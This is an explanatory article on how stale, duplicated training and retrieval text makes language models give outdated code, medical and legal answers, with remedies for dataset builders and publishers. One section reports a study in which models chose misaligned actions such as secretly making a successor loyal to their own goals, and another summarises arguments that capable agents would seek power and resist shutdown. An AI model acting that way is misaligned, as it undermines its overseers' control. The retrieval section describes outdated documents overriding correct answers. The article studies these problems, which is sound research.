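Programmers use libraries of ready-made functions. When a library's developers replace a function, they usually deprecate the old one first, which means it still works but they advise against using it and may remove it later. In June 2021, for example, PyTorch's developers deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

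Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often models still wrote deprecated library calls. They listed 145 replacements for such calls in eight Python libraries and found 28,125 functions in public code that used either the old call or the new one. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models write the next line. When a model wrote one of the two calls, it was the deprecated one 25% to 37% of the time.

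This rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts. The models used the old call 70% to 90% of the time when the original programmer had used it, and 9% to 18% of the time when the programmer had used the new one. In about a third of the prompts, the programmer had used the old call. If half had been like this, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49% instead of 37%. Some of what looks like outdated knowledge is therefore models continuing old code in the same style.

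Most of these models' training data isn't public, so Wang, Huang and colleagues used the public code they had found as a rough guide to it. If frequency explained everything, the libraries with the largest share of old calls in public code should also have the most deprecated calls in the models' output. The match is poor:

| Library | Old calls in the public code found | Deprecated calls in the models' output |
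|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 61% | 40–100% |
| Pandas | 50% | 30–80% |
| scikit-learn | 45% | under 20% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 50–70% |
| seaborn | 40% | 20–60% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | under 25% |
| NumPy | 16% | under 20% |
| SciPy | 14% | 30–50% |

The prompts came from the same public code, which should have brought the two columns closer together. The researchers' explanation is that old and new calls are harder to tell apart in some libraries than in others. In Transformers, both appear among many of the same variables and function names, with an overlap of 0.67 out of 1, while no other library exceeded 0.2. Frequency should matter more when the context gives a model so little help in telling old calls from new ones.

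Newer models have a similar problem with version numbers. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to name a version for every library they used. The median version was released between 9 and 31 months before the model's cutoff. The choices also varied little. For example, the `requests` library has had more than 50 releases, but 75% of the answers named the same one.

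Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that older library versions have had more time to accumulate in documentation and in the files that list a project's libraries. When nobody maintains the project, such a file is much like an abandoned mirror. But the researchers didn't count versions in any training data, and the lag has other possible causes. Three quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, so an older version may have suited them. The two extreme lags also depend on cutoffs that the researchers got by asking the models. For GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, the lag was about 16 months.

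Old library versions can be insecure as well as inconvenient. Between 37% and 56% of the tasks ended up with at least one version with a known security flaw, and for each model, most of those flaws were public before its cutoff. These rates probably overstate how often the models themselves chose flawed versions. When a model named no version, the researchers filled in the latest release, which would explain why the most common flawed version was Django 6.0.1, even though it is newer than most of the models' cutoffs.

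Telling a model about a change helps only partly. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, described 270 recent library changes to 11 models and asked for code that used each one. Given only a short description of the change, the models at least tried to follow it in 75% of their answers, and 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised that 43% to 66%. When models failed to follow a change, they used the old function in only 16% of cases, which would be roughly 4% of all answers, and left out the new function in 42%.

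The timing of a change seems to matter too. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, used further training to make three code models stop writing deprecated calls. Calls deprecated after a model's cutoff were considerably harder to remove than those deprecated before it, possibly because the training data contained little code that used the replacements for the later group.

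### Counting old files in a code corpus

Programmers keep a record of every change to a file, so researchers can count outdated code much more easily than outdated web pages. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) checked The Stack v2, a large corpus for training code models, against a database that covers most public projects. Of the 583 million distinct files in the corpus, 17.3% had a newer version in the database. In the smallest and most deduplicated edition, with 87 million files, the share was still 10.2%.

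Half of the changes were made by June 2020, about four years before the corpus came out, so the newer versions had long been available. About one in six of the outdated files in the full corpus had an update that appeared to fix a bug. In the deduplicated edition, almost 20,000 files had a newer version that fixed a publicly recorded security flaw.

This is close to the measurement missing for web text, but it counts distinct files and leaves out how many copies each one has. The lower share in the smaller edition doesn't show that deduplication removes old versions in particular, because that edition's builders also filtered the files and kept only 17 programming languages.

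Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, took the next step and compared the contents of this corpus with what models write. They used 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, each with its later fix, and checked whether the corpus contained the buggy version, the fixed one, both or neither. They then measured which version each model found less surprising. For StarCoder2-7B, which was trained on the corpus, the results were:

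| Versions in the corpus | Pairs in which the fix had the lower perplexity |
|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% |
| Neither | 57% |
| Both | 51% |
| Only the bug | 44% |

Compared with pairs absent from the corpus, exposure to only the old version shifted the model's preference by 13 points, and exposure to only the new version shifted it by 5. In their own completions, the models also reproduced the bug most often when the corpus contained only the bug, and including only the fix helped very little.

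Exposure is not the whole explanation, because the models wrote the bug more often than the fix even when the corpus contained neither. Programmers make these mistakes because they look natural, and models probably make them for the same reason. Another score, based on the least likely token in each line, favoured the fix in every group, and by more when only the bug was in the corpus. The bugs that appeared alone had also survived about twice as long as average, so they may differ from the others in ways that make them easier to repeat. The study tested only whether a version was present, so it can't show the effect of additional copies.

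### Superseded medical guidance

Medical societies revise their guidelines every few years, so a treatment recommended in 2018 may be wrong in 2024. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered successive guidelines from the same organisations and wrote 721 questions about points that had changed. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know".

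| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | The two wrong answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.5% | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% |

(The remaining answers were invalid or "I don't know".)

GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about ten times as often as the average wrong answer. Most of its mistakes were therefore answers that had once been right. The smaller models also chose the outdated advice more often than other wrong answers, but they guessed more, so their errors are weaker evidence of old knowledge.

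Accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues think newer guidance may be rarer in the training text, because researchers have had longer to cite the older guidelines. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) describes a similar decline in five models' average scores on more recent medical questions. It attributes the models' outdated answers to memorization and traces some of them to the training data.

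When Guan and colleagues asked what an older guideline had recommended, and named its year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which old guidelines dominate what the models know, because the models should then have found these questions easier. They may instead have known the old advice but failed to connect it with its year. In another test, the researchers asked whether a statement agreed with the guidelines in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 changed its answers at the right year in 3.6% of cases.

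Giving a model the new guideline helps a lot, as it does with code, though the model still gives some old advice. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a small test with five invented hepatitis B patients, run a few days after the World Health Organization revised its advice. GPT-4's agreement with the new guideline was 51% when it relied on memory and 91% when it could read the text. The model couldn't have learned about the revision in training, so the 51% reflects its cutoff and isn't evidence about the effect of duplicate pages.

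In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models the revised text for 1,709 changes. One small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its answers but fully applied it in only 58.5%. Even the strongest of the 14 models had a gap of 20 percentage points. Two clinicians reviewed a sample that included 144 answers that did not fully apply the revision, and judged 61 of those 144 clinically wrong.

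Such mistakes can affect treatment. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* cites an answer based on a 2010 protocol for determining brain death that no longer matches current American guidance. An outdated rule for staging a tumour can change the whole treatment plan, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026).

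### One forum post, many addresses

AI safety researchers publish much of their work as forum posts, which are unusually easy to copy. A technical post on LessWrong may also appear on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. GreaterWrong, an independent site, shows the same posts in a different layout. The author may also put the text on a personal blog, and volunteers run other reading sites and archives. A crawler can find one post at four or more addresses within days.

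GreaterWrong fetches posts from LessWrong, so when an author corrects a mistake, the correction appears on both sites, whereas an abandoned Wikipedia mirror keeps the old text. Live copies like GreaterWrong give forum posts more weight relative to documents that exist at one address, such as a government report. They don't by themselves favour old posts over new ones, because both get the same extra addresses.

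The most popular old texts have had time to be copied to other places. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the essays known as the Sequences between 2006 and 2009, mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias. They later moved to LessWrong, became a book in 2015, and now also have their own website. An essay from last month may be just as good, but it has had no time to be republished like this.

Deduplication could easily miss some of these copies because their comments differ. Suppose a 2,000-word post has 3,000 words of comments on LessWrong, and only 500 of those words also appear on the Alignment Forum. If the extractor keeps the comments, the two pages have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.5, and FineWeb's settings would match them only 5% of the time. If the extractor drops the comments, the pages are nearly identical and would almost certainly match, provided the deduplication program compares them.

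Someone could count the surviving copies in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's. The copies would matter most for obscure claims, such as a specialised argument that only a few people have written about, because mirrored pages might make up most of the text a model is trained on about that subject.

### A deadline that moved

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the dates when those duties begin are easy to check. Under the original law, most of these duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into certain regulated products on 2 August 2027. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

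Guides from 2024 and 2025 that give August 2026 as the EU AI Act's main deadline were correct when written. Many are presumably still online, and few law firms edit old newsletters. If people had written about the deadline at a steady rate since the Act took effect in August 2024, there would now be about 24 months of pages with the old date and four months with the new one, so about 86% of the pages would give the old date.

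If each old page also had twice as many surviving copies as each new one, the old pages' share would rise to 92%. Most of the imbalance in this example comes from original writing, and copies make it somewhat worse. The real imbalance is probably smaller, because the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, many pages since then mention both sets of dates, and the change was news.

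A fair test needs a model with enough training data from after July 2026. The question should name the high-risk duties, because 2 August 2026 is still the right date for other parts of the Act, including the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models. As in the study of office-holders, a researcher could ask the question once without a date and once "as of December 2026", to find models that have learned the change but still tend to give the older answer.

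A company that relied on the old date would think it was already breaking the law, when it had until December 2027 to comply.

### Why do models put the risk at 10%?

Other questions in AI safety have no agreed answer, and repetition could make an opinion on them look like a consensus. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

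| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did. Averaging each model's answers over five runs slightly exaggerates the difference. Judging by the study's reliability figures, answers from single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still about a quarter of the researchers' figure.

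Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. He finds it plausible that they reflect an average of what people have written, including published expert polls, as well as developers' choices in training the models to behave well. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. He warns that AI systems may give the impression that humans agree about the risk when they don't.

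Widely copied text could contribute to this. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 10%, and many articles have repeated his number. But 10% is also a round number that people might choose for any risk they consider serious but unlikely. Kauk didn't examine any training data, so his results can't distinguish a heavily copied estimate from one that many people reached separately.

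Some of the results don't fit a model that only repeats a familiar number. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Newer models' estimates were closer together, but no higher or lower than those of older models. They could be closer because of shared training text, similar alignment methods or, as Kauk also considers, the models' better knowledge of their own abilities.

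### Does text about AI change what a model does?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI affects the actions a model chooses. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in difficult situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

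The researchers then asked each model questions in which they told it that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and offered it a safe action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so they could test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

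| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large and extended to situations the added documents didn't cover. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may mean it had no strong leaning either way. Adding documents about bad behaviour made little difference to this, but the model developed a clear preference when the documents were about good behaviour.

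Much of the difference remained after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, so more text describing a bad idea doesn't always make the finished assistant more likely to act on it.

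The experiment shows that text about AI matters, but it isn't evidence that duplicates do. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million different documents, including research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, with about 2,800 of each kind for every situation they covered. Judging by the earlier experiments with invented facts, thousands of copies of a single story might have had a much smaller effect.

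The study doesn't compare old and new writing either. Its main source of web text, DCLM, comes from crawls made before 2023, so even the ordinary model learned about AI mostly from text that predates the widespread use of chatbots. It would be interesting to repeat the experiment with discussions of AI from 2025, which describe systems people actually use.

### Which framings are out of date?

Before 2020, much writing on AI safety imagined an advanced AI as an agent that maximises a utility function, a score for how good each possible outcome is. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the argument that almost any goal would give a capable agent of this kind reason to seek power and resist shutdown, because having more resources would make the goal easier to achieve and being switched off would make it harder.

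Some researchers think language models have made the picture of AI as a utility maximiser outdated. A language model learns from human writing, so it picks up a great deal about human values before anyone gives it a task. It can play many characters and doesn't obviously have one fixed goal. Older stories also often featured a machine that caused disaster by following an instruction too literally, whereas today's models are usually good at working out what people mean. On this view, an introduction to AI safety that starts with a utility maximiser describes a kind of system that nobody has built.

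Other researchers think the argument still holds, because it is about what pursuing any goal well requires and doesn't depend on how engineers build the system. Developers now train language models to complete long tasks, which rewards the models for overcoming obstacles. A model can also understand what people want without wanting it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a case of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with language models in mind. On this view, the chatbots of 2022 made the older argument look weaker than it was, and more capable agents are making it relevant again.

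Old text includes objections to the old framing, and new text includes defences of it. For example, in 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out on the Alignment Forum that *any* behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, so the mathematics alone doesn't show that an advanced AI would pursue goals in a dangerous way. Counting copies by date could show that a corpus gives extra weight to writing from 2014, but not that this writing is wrong.

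Extra weight on older texts could still mislead readers whichever side is right. In Kauk's study, 88% of the models' answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, ahead of competition, accidents and deliberate misuse. That may be the best answer, but it is also the cause that the older literature discussed most. Until someone can tell whether the models' agreement reflects the strength of the arguments or how often they were repeated, it adds little support to them.

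### The experiment with copies

Neither Kauk nor Tice and colleagues varied the number of copies of any text. A direct test would start with pairs of AI safety texts that disagree, such as a guide with the old EU deadline and one with the new deadline, or introductions that use the two framings. For each pair, researchers would randomly choose which text to repeat, as Wei and colleagues did in *Hubble*, and add it 1, 4, 16 or 64 times to otherwise identical training data.

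The test would need two comparison groups. In one, the model would train on the same number of independent texts making the same point, to show how much less (or more) a copy affects its answers than a text by a new author. In the other, it would train on extra copies of an unrelated text, to check whether repeating any text affects the answers.

The researchers could then measure whether each model recites the repeated wording, which deadline it gives, how high it rates the risk in Kauk's question, and which actions it chooses in the situations from *Alignment Pretraining*. To measure framing, they could ask each model for a short introduction to AI safety and have readers classify the text without knowing which model wrote it. The readers should include people from both sides of the dispute and judge only which framing a text uses, not whether it is outdated.

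This might be affordable for an academic group. Each full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on a high-end H100 chip, but Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of training. A test that started from an existing model and repeated only that stage might take around 2,000 hours per version. Since late copies have a stronger effect than early ones, at least one version should spread the copies over a full run.

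## What can dataset builders, model users and publishers do about it?

Stale copies are easiest to deal with before training. Builders can group the versions of a page, date them, choose which one to keep and decide how often it appears in the training data. Developers can also separate text by date during training or update a finished model. Users and publishers mostly have to work around what a model has already learned.

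### Forty-two copies of one article

Suppose a crawl contains 42 copies of an encyclopedia article. Forty are stale, ten copies each of four old versions, and the other two are identical copies of the current version. The share of current text that remains depends on what the builder does:

| Treatment | Old texts left | Current texts left | Current share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 | 4.8% |
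| Remove exact duplicates | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Remove exact duplicates, then show the current text four times | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Merge all versions, keep one copy at random | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 4.8% on average |
| Merge all versions, keep the newest | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Over many articles like this one, merging everything and keeping a random copy leaves the same share of current text as doing nothing. According to *Fine PT-PT Web*, this method is the default in Datatrove, a widely used data-processing library. If the builder removes exact duplicates first, the builder draws from five texts and the share is 20%.

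Giving the current text extra weight can work, as the tripled Wikipedia copy in the Pile showed, but outweighing several old versions takes a lot of repetition. If four old versions each appear once, the builder would have to include the current text 36 times for it to make up 90% of the copies, which would also make the model more likely to reproduce it verbatim.

Keeping the newest copy is the best treatment in the table, but only if the deduplication program groups all 42 copies as one article. If it matches the current version with just one of the old versions, three old versions remain and the current one makes up 25% of the texts left.

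### Which copy should survive?

*K2-V2* preferred curated documents to Common Crawl documents, and recent documents to older ones, when selecting from each cluster of near-duplicates. It reports that small clusters typically come from a page that someone keeps editing, such as a staff list, while clusters of 1,000 or more usually contain standard text such as terms and conditions. Preferring recent copies is most useful in the small clusters, where the versions differ in age.

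They then repeated the surviving documents according to cluster size. Under their weights, the current article in the cluster of 42 would appear five times and the old versions not at all, so the stale copies would add weight to the text that replaced them. This is probably the best use of duplicate counts for subjects that change, provided the surviving document is current.

The preference for curated sources can also keep outdated text. K2-V2's copy of Wikipedia dates from late 2023, while its web pages run to July 2024. If an editor corrected an article in March 2024 and Common Crawl captured the correction in June, the rule would keep the uncorrected curated copy, assuming it ranks source above date. Most mirrors are probably more out of date than a 2023 copy, so the rule may still help on balance.

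The company Reflection used a different order of preference for its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, when two documents match, its developers remove the one that ranks lower on source priority and document quality, with fixed rules to break ties. The report mentions no preference for newer text. Two versions of one page usually have the same source and almost the same quality, so the tie-breaker may often decide which one stays. Using the date as the first tie-breaker would be a small change, and it wouldn't let a badly written new page replace a good old one.

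Other builders rely on crawl order. The builders of a later version of the RedPajama corpus deduplicated from the newest snapshot to the oldest, so the newest capture survived (*RedPajama*, 2024). Like the rule Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, this can fail when a crawler captures a stale mirror after the original. If the crawler had reached the 42 copies in random order, the last capture would be current only 4.8% of the time.

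Builders might do better to keep the version whose text first appeared most recently. A stale mirror may have the latest capture date, but its text first appeared before the correction, so this rule would keep the corrected version. Builders would have to record the earliest capture date of every text before removing exact duplicates. The rule would still fail if the mirror's menus or advertisements survived text extraction, because the page would then look like a new text.

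Some documents have no useful date, but a program could estimate one from their wording. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, trained models on text from different periods and combined them to predict when a document was written. The combination did better than a single model trained on the whole range. A mirror keeps the original's wording, so an estimate based on wording should depend less on when the page was captured, though nobody seems to have tested this on mirrors.

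Builders who publish their data can also let users decide which duplicates to keep. The pipeline behind *Fine PT-PT Web* can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster and the cluster's size. *xGen-small Technical Report* describes a corpus that keeps several near-duplicates per cluster instead of one. If such a corpus also includes capture dates, developers can keep only the newest versions or study how a page changed.

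None of these rules affects outdated claims or framings that many people wrote independently.

### Separating text by date

Developers can also train separate models on text from different years. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six small models, each on pages crawled in a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about a given year, their system ignores the models trained on later crawls and combines the predictions of the rest:

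P(next token) = Σ wₖPₖ(next token)

Pₖ is the probability that model *k* gives to the token, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The researchers tried both equal weights and weights chosen by a small trained network.

They tested the system on 10,063 questions whose answers changed over time. It reduced the number of answers from the future by up to 15%, and the versions with trained weights scored about 3% higher than single models with 3 billion parameters. (The six models have 480 million parameters each, or 2.9 billion together, so the system is not much smaller than the models it beat.)

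However, ignoring later models doesn't help with questions about the present, because all six models contribute to an answer about 2024. Suppose the newest model gives the current answer a probability of 80%, while the others give it almost none. With equal weights, the combined probability is only about 13%. Trained weights could do better, but the newest model is also trained on old pages that the crawler captured again in 2023 and 2024.

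Splitting the data also made the system less capable. Its best version averaged 0.496 on eight general benchmarks, compared with 0.525 for a single model trained on all the text. The researchers put the average loss at 5.6%.

Yan and colleagues trained each of their twelve dated models without text from after its cutoff date, to test whether a model could predict share prices from news without having been trained on what happened next. They applied the same cutoffs to the examples used to train the models to follow instructions. A program accepted an answer only if every word in it came from that year's source document or a list of common connecting words.

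Their models' average scores on general benchmarks ranged only from 39.4 for the 2013 cutoff to 41.8 for the 2024 cutoff. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to favour newer crawls, because it suggests that general skills depend little on the year of the crawl, at least in models with 1.3 billion parameters.

A cutoff doesn't exclude old pages, because a model trained on crawls from 2024 can still learn from a 2015 page that the crawler captured again in 2024.

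### Updating a finished model

Training a new model every year is expensive, so developers may prefer to continue training an existing one on newer crawls. The six models that Öncel and colleagues updated this way gained 0.043 on later events and 0.027 on earlier ones, as described above.

The updates could be short. Training on 6 billion tokens from the highest-rated pages worked about as well as training on 40 billion from a broader selection, though one model gained slightly more from the larger set. Performance levelled off within the first third of training. Average scores on 13 general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of the original models' scores, although one model's score on a common-sense test fell by 0.06.

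These averages combine many gains and losses. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, the larger OLMo 2 model went from wrong to right on 26.0% and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across all the researchers' settings, models that gained ten more correct answers also lost roughly six more. An update can therefore make a model more accurate overall while replacing correct answers that users relied on with wrong ones.

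It's also unclear how much the models learned about new events. Öncel and colleagues wrote more questions from articles published after the last crawl they used, so the training data could not have covered those events. The average score on these questions still rose by 0.028. Some of the 0.043 gain may therefore reflect better background knowledge or a general improvement at answering such questions. The two sets of questions differ, so one can't simply subtract one gain from the other.

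The news questions also don't test whether a model stops giving an outdated answer once it has learned the new one. A developer could try leaving out recaptured pages that haven't changed since the last update. But seeing those pages again may have protected the models from forgetting more, so leaving them out would need its own test.

Developers can also add newer text before training ends. Beam's developers prepare the whole sequence of training text in advance, and when valuable data arrives during a run, they rebuild only the part the model hasn't reached. This puts the additions late in training, when copies had the strongest effect on memorization in the *Hubble* experiments. Old pages remain in the rest of the sequence unless the developers remove them too.

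### Retrieval can bring stale copies back

Users can often help a model choose the newer answer by giving a date in the question. Asking for the "current" answer helps much less, as the experiments with office-holders showed. For facts that change often, it's usually better to let the model look them up.

Retrieval software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt. This works well if the results are current, but a stale mirror can do more damage in a prompt than in training data, because it appears right next to the question.

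In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official advice or rules had changed. They measured how often an outdated document made a model wrongly answer questions it had answered correctly by itself. When the document had a neutral heading, this happened on 30% of these questions for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

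A capable model isn't necessarily safer from outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, and a single outdated document changed 74 of those answers. When the researchers gave open models a current document instead, the models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. The models used the evidence they were given but had trouble distinguishing current evidence from outdated evidence.

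The test is harsher than an ordinary web search because each "document" was little more than one sentence of advice with a year, and no newer document contradicted it. But retrieving current documents doesn't fully solve the problem. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information in retrieval, found that adding outdated passages to current ones substantially lowered accuracy. Outdated passages alone were worse than retrieving nothing relevant.

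In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old advice but dated the question either before or after the advice became outdated. Changing the date made little difference to the answers. When the researchers also stated the date the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A business that lets a model search the company's documents should therefore record when each document stopped applying, as well as when it was written.

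The search step can also return outdated pages. Ordinary search models match documents by meaning, so "Who is the president?" matches pages about every president. Kim and colleagues trained search models to prefer documents from one period. On questions about 2021, the model trained for that year scored 42.9 out of 100 for how highly it ranked the right documents, compared with 35.2 for the model without this training. A version trained for 2018 scored only 11.6 on the same questions, so a search model can go out of date too.

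Search tools would handle mirrors better if they grouped identical results before choosing which ones to show. If a tool picked five of the 42 article copies at random, the chance of including a current one would be only 23%. If it grouped identical texts first, the five results would be the five versions, including the current one. The model would still have to choose the right version, so each result should show its date and original source. For an important question, a user should open the original site and check whether the page has changed.

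### What publishers can do

Publishers often leave old pages online with a warning. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, did this with the documentation for old versions of its software. The pages had a visible notice, a tag meant to keep them out of search results, and a canonical link, which is a line of code that gives the address of the preferred version.

These signals didn't keep training crawlers away. Cloudflare's *Redirects for AI Training enforces canonical content* (2026) reports that AI crawlers visited the company's developer site 4.8 million times in 30 days and fetched outdated pages at the same rate as current ones. In March 2026, OpenAI's crawler alone fetched old pages from one part of the documentation about 46,000 times.

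This evidence covers what crawlers download, which isn't necessarily what models train on. Before training, a developer could still discard pages that carry a warning or use canonical links to group versions of the same page. Cloudflare also found that an AI assistant gave an outdated command for one of its tools, but one answer isn't enough to show that the crawled pages were the cause.

Cloudflare offers its paying customers a stronger measure. When a known training crawler requests an old page, the server redirects it to the address in the page's canonical link. In the first week on Cloudflare's own documentation, the server redirected every such request for a page whose canonical link pointed to a different address. This shows that the redirect works on the server, but not that crawlers collected the new pages or that any model improved. Cloudflare says it still has to verify its hypothesis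 that this leads to better answers.

The measure can't do much about mirrors. Cloudflare's documentation, *Redirects for AI Training*, states that the feature ignores canonical links to other sites, so a mirror that names the original as its preferred version won't trigger a redirect. The feature also doesn't cover unrecognised crawlers or pages that developers have already collected.

For mirrors, publishers may do better to put dates in the sentences themselves. Unlike "The limit is now 5 MiB", the sentence "As of October 2026, the limit is 5 MiB" stays true after the limit changes, even on an abandoned copy. A date in the sentence is also more likely to survive text extraction than a date in the page's code. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that, on a page that is already out of date, a sentence such as "This rule applied until March 2025" would be more useful than a general warning.

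Publishers can also correct a page at its existing address. A dataset builder who keeps only the latest capture from each address will then remove the old version automatically. If the publisher posts the correction at a new address, both versions may stay in the dataset.

Correcting copies on other people's sites is harder, since the publisher has to find them and persuade each owner to make the change. Offering a feed that updates the copies automatically is easier, and GreaterWrong's copies of LessWrong posts update this way. A feed suits partners who want to be accurate, but it won't reach abandoned sites.

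### Wrong dates, worse copies and lost history

Every remedy that favours new text depends on accurate dates, and web dates are often wrong. A site may put this year's date in the footer of every page, or reset the publication date when it moves to new software. Ahmed and colleagues tested a program that moved recent documents up the search results. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates the program helped little, and with wrong dates it could favour the outdated document.

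The newest version can also be worse than the one before, since someone may have vandalised the article or a site may have had a cheap language model rewrite it. FineWeb's global pass favoured the newest captures but left poorer text. A sensible compromise is to remove poor copies first and use dates only to choose among the good ones, though this would still sometimes keep a well-written page with a new mistake.

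Removing old versions of pages also removes information about the past. A lawyer may need to know what the minimum wage was in 2019, and a doctor reading an old patient record may need the guideline that applied at the time. A model trained only on the newest version of every page would be worse at answering such questions, and it might also be worse at explaining why the current rules replaced the old ones.

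For important pages, a builder could keep one copy of each version and add a line saying when it was current. Faro and colleagues describe work by Dhingra and others, who put a date before each piece of training text. This let the model take the date into account and made the model easier to update. In the example with 42 copies, the builder would keep five dated texts, so the model could learn which answer belonged to which period. But many users ask questions without giving a date, and four of the five texts would still give old answers, so the builder would also have to give the current version extra weight.
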